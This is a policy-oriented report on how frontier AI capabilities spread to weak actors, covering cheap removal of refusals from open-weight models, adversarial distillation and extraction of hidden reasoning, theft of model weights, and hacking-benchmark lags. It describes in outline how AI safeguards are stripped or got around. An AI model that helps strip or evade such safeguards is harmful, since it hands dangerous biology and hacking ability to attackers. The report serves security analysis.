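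DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known published example. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800-hours at $2 each. This figure covers only chip time and is about 5 percent of what V3 cost to train. A few months earlier, MiniMax had reported spending $534,700 on three weeks of reinforcement learning for its M1 model. Both companies started from large models they had already paid to train. For Grok 4, a frontier model, reinforcement learning reportedly took about half of the training compute and would have cost around $245 million.

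Adapting a model can cost anything from the price of a dinner to a large part of the cost of a frontier training run. Proliferation risk depends largely on how much more dangerous someone can make a model at the cheaper end.

### Testing the worst case

Users of an open-weight model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer who tests only the released version therefore learns little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

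Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure budget for chips, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

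The adapted biology model did well on written questions and beat the human expert baseline on one test. But it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, its average was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts did not improve its results.

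The adapted models performed worse than o3 overall across biology and hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

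The seven-figure budget was in the same range as the cost of originally training the model. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4 million at $2 an hour. If skilled researchers with that much money couldn't push gpt-oss clearly past o3, a weak actor with a few hundred dollars probably couldn't either.

However, that conclusion applies to one base model, and a stronger one would start from a higher level. Most of the tests also measured knowledge and problem-solving on a computer, which are only part of what an attack requires.

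The comparison with other open-weight models is less reliable, because Wallace and colleagues did not also adapt those models. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the others could do, so gpt-oss may have added even less than it appeared to. Judging each release by what is already available can also let the total danger keep growing, because each new open-weight model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

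Some later models may hardly need adapting for misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix such flaws for every user, but Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded.

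### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training text, so an attacker would have to teach the model the subject. In principle, this takes away the main reason fine-tuning is cheap.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with most of the material related to biological threats removed. To find that material, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then checked those documents more closely with a classifier, a small model trained to sort text. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

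Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subjects without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pre-training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

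Even the largest of these attacks, however, took little chip time. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine H100-hours, and costs about $40. A hundred times as much compute would cost about $4,000, and the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would resist that much fine-tuning. An attacker would have more trouble finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and judging whether it is accurate. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who lack expertise, who would also gain the most from a model that has it.

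A more direct way around filtering is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use it there, for example when it appeared in web search results. A model that reasons well and can read documents depends less on what it memorized in training. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialized facts, which a developer can leave out with little effect on the model's other abilities. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to a different goal, so it would be hard to remove without making the model worse at programming.

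Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI screened gpt-oss's training text for hazardous biological knowledge and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets. After both models were fine-tuned in the same way to remove refusals, they scored about the same on biology tests. This is a weak test of filtering, because a model can learn a fact from the remaining documents. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the data, since halving it made so little difference.

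Filtering can't help with models already released. It also works only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, because an attacker can download whichever model has the most useful knowledge.

### Buying the results of someone else's training

To distill a closed model, competitors send the model (the "teacher") many tasks, save its answers, and train a "student" model on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, notes that companies also distill their own models to make smaller versions. A company that owns the teacher can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations, while an outsider usually gets only text.

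Distillation saves money because of the gap between training and inference costs. A developer may pay for many failed attempts before a model learns to solve a difficult kind of task, but a distiller can collect the model's finished solutions for the price of inference.

Suppose someone distilling a model buys 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million output tokens. The answers cost $500,000, and the prompts cost extra. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on those 20 billion tokens takes about 3,100 H100-hours, which adds $15,000. The total is about a thousandth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

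Distillation requires a student model that is already capable, so the distiller must train one or download one. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that distilling at scale still requires advanced chips, which is one of the company's arguments for export controls.

The most valuable output is the teacher's reasoning, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide most of it or show users only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats hiding the reasoning as a safety measure. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those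 that learned from summaries. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy but also harder for its customers to supervise. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because they often contain the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

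### How much have competitors collected?

Anthropic has published counts of the exchanges (a request to Claude and its response) that it attributes to Chinese companies. Its February 2026 report covered three companies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, described campaigns by seven and gave totals for five.

| Company | February report | September report |
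|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (GLM) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, though the reports cover different companies and periods. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the September report's, so adding the two numbers could count some exchanges twice.

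OpenAI has also reported distillation. According to Just Security, the company told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another operation, which began in early July 2026 and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence.

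Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations as baseless in fact and law.

### Does distillation explain the competitors' progress?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In its own experiments, it found that distillation can greatly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in whether the claim is accepted, and it supports export controls, which would look less effective if the Chinese companies had caught up on their own.

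Others doubt that distillation accounts for so much. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed to the model's technical innovations. That was in July, before Anthropic published its count of 23 million exchanges by Moonshot. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in late October that official and company disclosures still didn't measure how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI.

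The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that contribution. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software, which is closer to using a coding assistant than to imitating a model.

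The amount of text doesn't settle the question either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1 percent of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. But a small amount of text can have a large effect late in training, when a developer turns a text predictor into a useful agent. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but only the companies concerned could run it on their own models.

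Distillation probably explains a good deal of these models' skill at coding and long tasks, which the campaigns targeted, but much less of the general knowledge they gained from pre-training. DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and the first Anthropic report, a year later, attributed only 150,000 exchanges to the company. DeepSeek's collection of OpenAI's outputs may have mattered more, but Just Security's account doesn't give the volume.

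Few weak actors could run campaigns of this size, but they benefit when a company publishes a distilled model's weights. Anyone can then adapt the model at the prices above, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to it. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, because the model also learns general reasoning. Blocking dangerous questions would therefore not be enough to stop those abilities from spreading.

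Stronger safeguards can still lead a distiller to switch to another model. Z.ai tried to distill Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the model's protections spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

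## What does stealing a model save, and what must the thief still pay for?

Someone who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, while distillation transfers only some of them. They can also run the model with nobody watching.

### What the thief gets for free

Model weights take up little storage relative to what they cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, puts GPT-4's weights in the terabytes and cites a reported training cost of $78 million, which works out to tens of thousands of dollars per gigabyte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, at 865 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary portable hard drive.

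The thief avoids paying for the final training run and for the experiments behind it, which usually cost more. But the thief gets only the result of that research. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the methods that improve AI systems are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, so a thief usually can't take them as a single file. A thief with only the weights has little idea how to make the next model. When the developer releases a better one a few months later, the thief has to steal again or fall behind.

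RAND says a thief still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. In 2024, it estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parameters fit together. RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the weights, and considers it harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can remember it.

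A thief who wants to run many copies also has to pay for electricity, engineers and good serving software. The developer has spent months tuning its software to the model, and the thief has to do that work from scratch.

### How much of the bill disappears

If T is the cost of training and I is what the thief spends on inference, then:

- share of total cost avoided = T / (T + I)

The table sets T at $1 billion, about twice the estimated cost of the Grok 4 training run. The last column shows what the inference budget would rent in November 2026 to run a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at $43.60 an hour for a server that runs 28 copies.

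| Thief | Spending on inference | Share of cost avoided | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 99.999% | 28 for nine days |
| Criminal group | $10 million | 99% | 730 for a year |
| Rival state | $10 billion | 9% | 730,000 for a year |

A closed frontier model would probably need more hardware than V4-Pro, roughly 10 to 60 times as much per agent, judging by Li and Bye's estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run. The criminal group could then run between a dozen and about 70 copies.

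Each thief avoids the same $1 billion training cost, but the individual and the criminal group don't really save that money, because they would never have trained the model themselves. They would otherwise download an open-weight model or pay the developer for access, and both are usually cheaper than running stolen weights. Running a single copy on that $43.60-an-hour server, at 50 tokens a second, costs about $240 per million tokens, almost ten times a list price of $25. Theft makes sense for small users only if no open-weight model can do the work and the developer would refuse or report it.

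A state that could train its own model still saves a substantial amount of money by stealing one, but the share of the cost it avoids depends on what counts as training. If the state would also have had to do the research, and T is $10 billion, theft avoids half the cost instead of 9 percent.

### Does inference scaling make theft less worthwhile?

Ord argues that stealing a model becomes less valuable as inference use grows, at least for thieves who want to use the model on a large scale. He imagines that training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use a hundred times as much inference on each task. A thief would still have to pay for all of that inference.

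By the formula, a criminal group that wanted the same amount of work as before would pay $1 billion for inference instead of $10 million, and theft would save it 50 percent of the combined cost of training and inference instead of 99 percent. The state's saving would fall from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. Theft would still save each of them $1 billion, but a group with a fixed budget of $10 million would get a hundredth as much work done.

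Ord's claim looks stronger when we compare against a model that reached the same ability through pre-training alone. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. A hundredfold increase in inference would then replace 9 to 100 times as much pre-training, which might have cost $9 billion to $100 billion. Someone who stole the heavily pre-trained model would avoid that expense, while someone who stole the model that relies on inference would still have to pay for the extra inference. However, the heavily pre-trained model would be larger, so each token would cost more to generate.

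Falling prices help the developer more than the thief, because a thief who has only last year's weights benefits from cheaper chips and better serving software but not from newer models that do the same work with fewer tokens.

Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done very well, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. A thousand tasks at a hundred times Claude Fable 5.1's price would cost about $376,000, and the thief would still avoid 99.96 percent of the total cost. A weaker model might also reach the level this kind of thief needs with enough inference compute, if the gains don't level off first, so developers might have to guard older models as carefully as their newest ones.

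### A state with fewer chips than its victim

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is the leading American company's newest model, and the company uses it mainly for its own research. The value of the theft depends on how many chips China can run Agent-2 on.

Dean projects that China will keep about 12 percent of the world's AI compute through 2027 and bring more and more of it into a single national project. At the end of 2026, that share of Dean's world total would be 4.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 6.7 million for the leading company in early 2027. If China used every chip it had, it could run about 70 percent as many copies of the stolen model as the leading company could. That would take an enormous reorganization, since by Dean's estimate only about a fifth of the compute China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced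 AI.

Evidence from individual sites suggests a much larger gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei had probably installed. They estimated that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much.

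If the number of copies is proportional to computing power, Horinger could run about 117,000 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or perhaps 2,000 to 12,000 copies of a stolen frontier model. Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many of either. Huawei's chips differ from Nvidia's in memory and software, so the thief's actual disadvantage could be larger.

But a state has more than one data centre, and so do most of its likely victims. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. They count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, these chips equal about 0.9 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power had been growing around fourfold a year, while Epoch AI puts the growth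 of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold. At those rates, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 3.3 to 4.4 million H100s by the autumn of 2026.

| Thief's hardware | Victim's hardware | Thief's copies as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Huawei 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 | OpenAI's fleet in autumn 2026 | 20 to 27% |
| All of China's AI chips in Dean's forecast | The leading company in *AI 2027* | About 70% |

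The second row leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own, rent abroad or smuggle in, as well as everything Huawei has sold since March. Dean thinks the number of smuggled chips alone is significant. A determined government could probably do better than 27 percent, but only by taking chips from companies that already use them.

The shortage of chips also makes theft more tempting, because it lengthens the time a state needs to train a model itself. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million H100-hours. Horinger would need about four months for a run that size, and Colossus 2 about nine days. For a run ten times as large, Horinger would need three and a half years and Colossus 2 three months. Theft could therefore save a Chinese developer years of training time, though the developer could then run only a modest number of copies of the model.

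The hardware is also much more expensive than the training run the thief avoids. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the operating buildings at $6.4 billion and their capacity at 170 megawatts of power for computing. If the equipment lasts four years and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site costs about $1.7 billion a year, including its capital cost. Stealing a model that cost $1 billion to train would avoid 37 percent of the combined cost of training and the first year at the site. A government that has already built the site might ignore the construction cost, and the theft would then appear to save a larger share.

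To use a stolen model for AI research, the thief needs chips for experiments as well as for running copies. By the formula that fits the research speeds in *AI 2027*, a thief with a quarter of the victim's chips for each purpose would progress a quarter as fast. The thief would catch up at the time of the theft and then fall behind again.

China's position will probably not improve much before 2028 if it relies on its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of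 Nvidia's.

Imports could change this much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those H200s would have over three times the computing power of the Huawei chips in the table. Export controls therefore limit what a stolen model is worth, though they do nothing to stop the theft.

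### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
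| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | States that can carry out more than a hundred such operations a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most |

For the first four levels, RAND expects the protection to "likely" work. For level 5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim so.

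Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight. At level 5, a developer would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Those copies are a problem because customers expect the model to be online all the time. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

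The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's upper levels are therefore an informed compromise, and nobody can be sure that a company meeting them is safe.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

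Developers rarely state which of RAND's security levels they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit Far.ai, the speaker says researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND's level 2 already requires developers to store weights only on servers.

The most recent account is a *Financial Times* report from December 4, 2026, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Its main finding, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), is that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets level 3.

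Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That may be a fair criticism of the reviewers' methods, but it doesn't contradict their conclusion about states, and Anthropic admitted similar weaknesses in its own August risk report. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. Its safeguards do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard, and that it is investing heavily to get there.

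A company at security level 3 should be able to keep out individuals and criminal groups, who would save at least 99 percent of the cost of having such a model by stealing it. States are the attackers most likely to succeed. They save a smaller share of the cost but have the chips to run far more copies. If companies are slightly below level 3, insiders are also a danger.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. The formula partly supports this view. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some of its commercial advantage,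 but others bear most of the harm if the thief misuses the model, so the developer has too little reason to pay for level 4 or 5. Work on level 5 has started, with a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026, but RAND expected some of the necessary measures to take years.

Faisal mentions no actual theft, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed that anyone has stolen a closed frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

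However, RAND cites leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. It considers at least one of these an irreversible leak of a leading model. Both developers had already shared the models with outsiders. Such a leak changes the economics because once one person publishes the weights, everyone else can get them without stealing anything.

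## How soon do weak actors get frontier capabilities, and what can they do with them?

Model weights rarely leak, but several companies publish theirs. A weak actor, meaning a person, group or small state that could never afford to train a frontier model, can therefore wait until an open-weight model catches up. For hacking, that wait was roughly four to seven months in most tests in 2026.

### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

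Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread of AI capabilities to the falling cost of training. Chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computation, so the same money buys a better model every year. For an investment of i dollars, a model's performance p is:

- p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so the same performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

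This progress lets more people afford to train a model of any given quality (the access effect) and lets everyone train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual who each keep spending the same amount. The large developer reaches a dangerous capability first and the individual last, but by the time the individual does, the large developer has a much stronger model. In practice, the leaders also increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead.

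If weak actors had to train their own models, they would wait for years. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.9 each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 2.8 and cheaper chips a factor of 1.4. At that rate, the cost of matching Grok 4 would fall from $490 million to $1 million in about four and a half years, and to $1,000 in about nine and a half.

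Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only models they have trained themselves, then drop that assumption. Downloading published weights cuts the wait for frontier capabilities from years to months, because people only have to wait until one developer willing to publish its weights catches up with the leader.

A developer that catches up with the leader may need far less compute than the leader did. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 six and a half months after Grok 4 and trained it with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/86 of the compute used for Grok 4. The difference would be smaller against Grok 4's rivals, which had reached similar ability with less compute, and distillation may have helped Moonshot.

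Weak actors may get some dangerous tools almost as soon as frontier developers do. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. On H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed, at $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs less than $200. A specialized model that helped to design pathogens might be just as cheap to train, although its developer would still need the right data and expertise.

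### Do small budgets eventually catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues predict that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep spending much more than everyone else. They compare a person who always spends $1,000 on training with a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

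- loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of what remains above that floor, so the leader gains less from each successive increase. Under these equations, if both start with $1,000 in 2017, the gap peaks at about 0.20 in 2020 and is about half that in 2026.

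The gap closes faster for someone who runs other people's models on a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running models gets nine times cheaper each year, so this person can soon afford the best model available and is no longer at a disadvantage. Most weak actors are closer to this situation, but they need someone to give them access to the model.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. But they found that the gap between models of a fixed size and the best ones was constant or growing, though the data were sparse.

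Epoch AI's later figures show no convergence between open-weight and closed models either. The average gap on its index was about 7 points in its October 2025 analysis and 8 points in its analysis of January to May 2026. The second figure has a margin of error from 7 to 11 points, so the gap may not have changed. These figures test the prediction only indirectly, because the companies that publish weights have growing budgets rather than fixed ones. But growing budgets should have made it easier for them to catch up.

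Whether models appear to converge also depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, compares that open-weight model with Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 95.5% | 97.7% |
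| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so they look almost equal. Pilz and colleagues expected smaller actors to catch up at such performance ceilings. On the other two tests, where both models are well below the maximum, the closed model scores about two to three times as high.

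Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that completes each step 99 percent of the time will finish a 32-step attack 72 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues accept that tasks with several steps preserve the leaders' advantage for longer, and that their prediction of convergence may fail when opponents look for each other's weaknesses. Serious cyberattacks have both features, so the prediction is a poor guide to how hacking skills will spread.

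### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures the general lag between open-weight and closed models by taking the best open-weight model available each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

This method favors open-weight models, because it counts a model as having caught up when its score is lower but within the margin of error. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag in 2026 rises to six months. The 8-point gap in scores implies a similar lag of about seven months, because Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

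*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from July 2026 on two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

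In the second kind of test, the model has to attack a simulated network from beginning to end. One of these networks, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI's lag of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model on each test, and others can be further behind. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

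CAISI got similar results for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February, and its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits. The lag depends heavily on which skill is tested. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at building exploits.

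In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June, though neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made that spring, but at least one had done so by November.

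An individual may still be unable to run a model that needs a data centre, so in August 2025 Epoch AI looked at models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. Such a card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters if each weight is stored at 4 bits. These models trailed the frontier by about six to seven months on three of Epoch AI's four measures and by twelve months on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences.

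Those tests left room for only 8,000 tokens of context. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory takes up so much space that the largest model the card can hold drops to about 25 billion parameters. An AI agent working through a long attack would need far more context than that, so these figures probably understate the lag for running one at home.

| Measurement | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
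| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card, general ability | 6 to 12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023, general ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026, general ability | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models of 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
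| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 for hacking, 6 overall |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4 to 5 |

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI count back from the day an open-weight model is released, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI uses a daily average, which includes the time between releases, when the lag grows.

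The true general gap may be longer than Epoch AI's figures, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves, and a gap measured from release leaves out that time. It seems reasonable to expect a new hacking ability to be available for download about half a year after its first release, but a forecast for any particular ability could easily be wrong by several months.

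### The price of one success

Once a capable model is available, using it costs little. AISI compared the cost of using each open-weight model with the cost of using an older closed model of similar ability. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. A run is one attempt, limited to 100 million tokens, on a simulated network.

| Models | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per run, closed | Cost per run, open-weight |
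|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | $85 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | $85 | $1.19 |

These are calculations from the developers' advertised prices. Running the model on a privately rented server can cost much more per token.

An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying, and the average cost is:

- cost of one success = cost per attempt / chance of success

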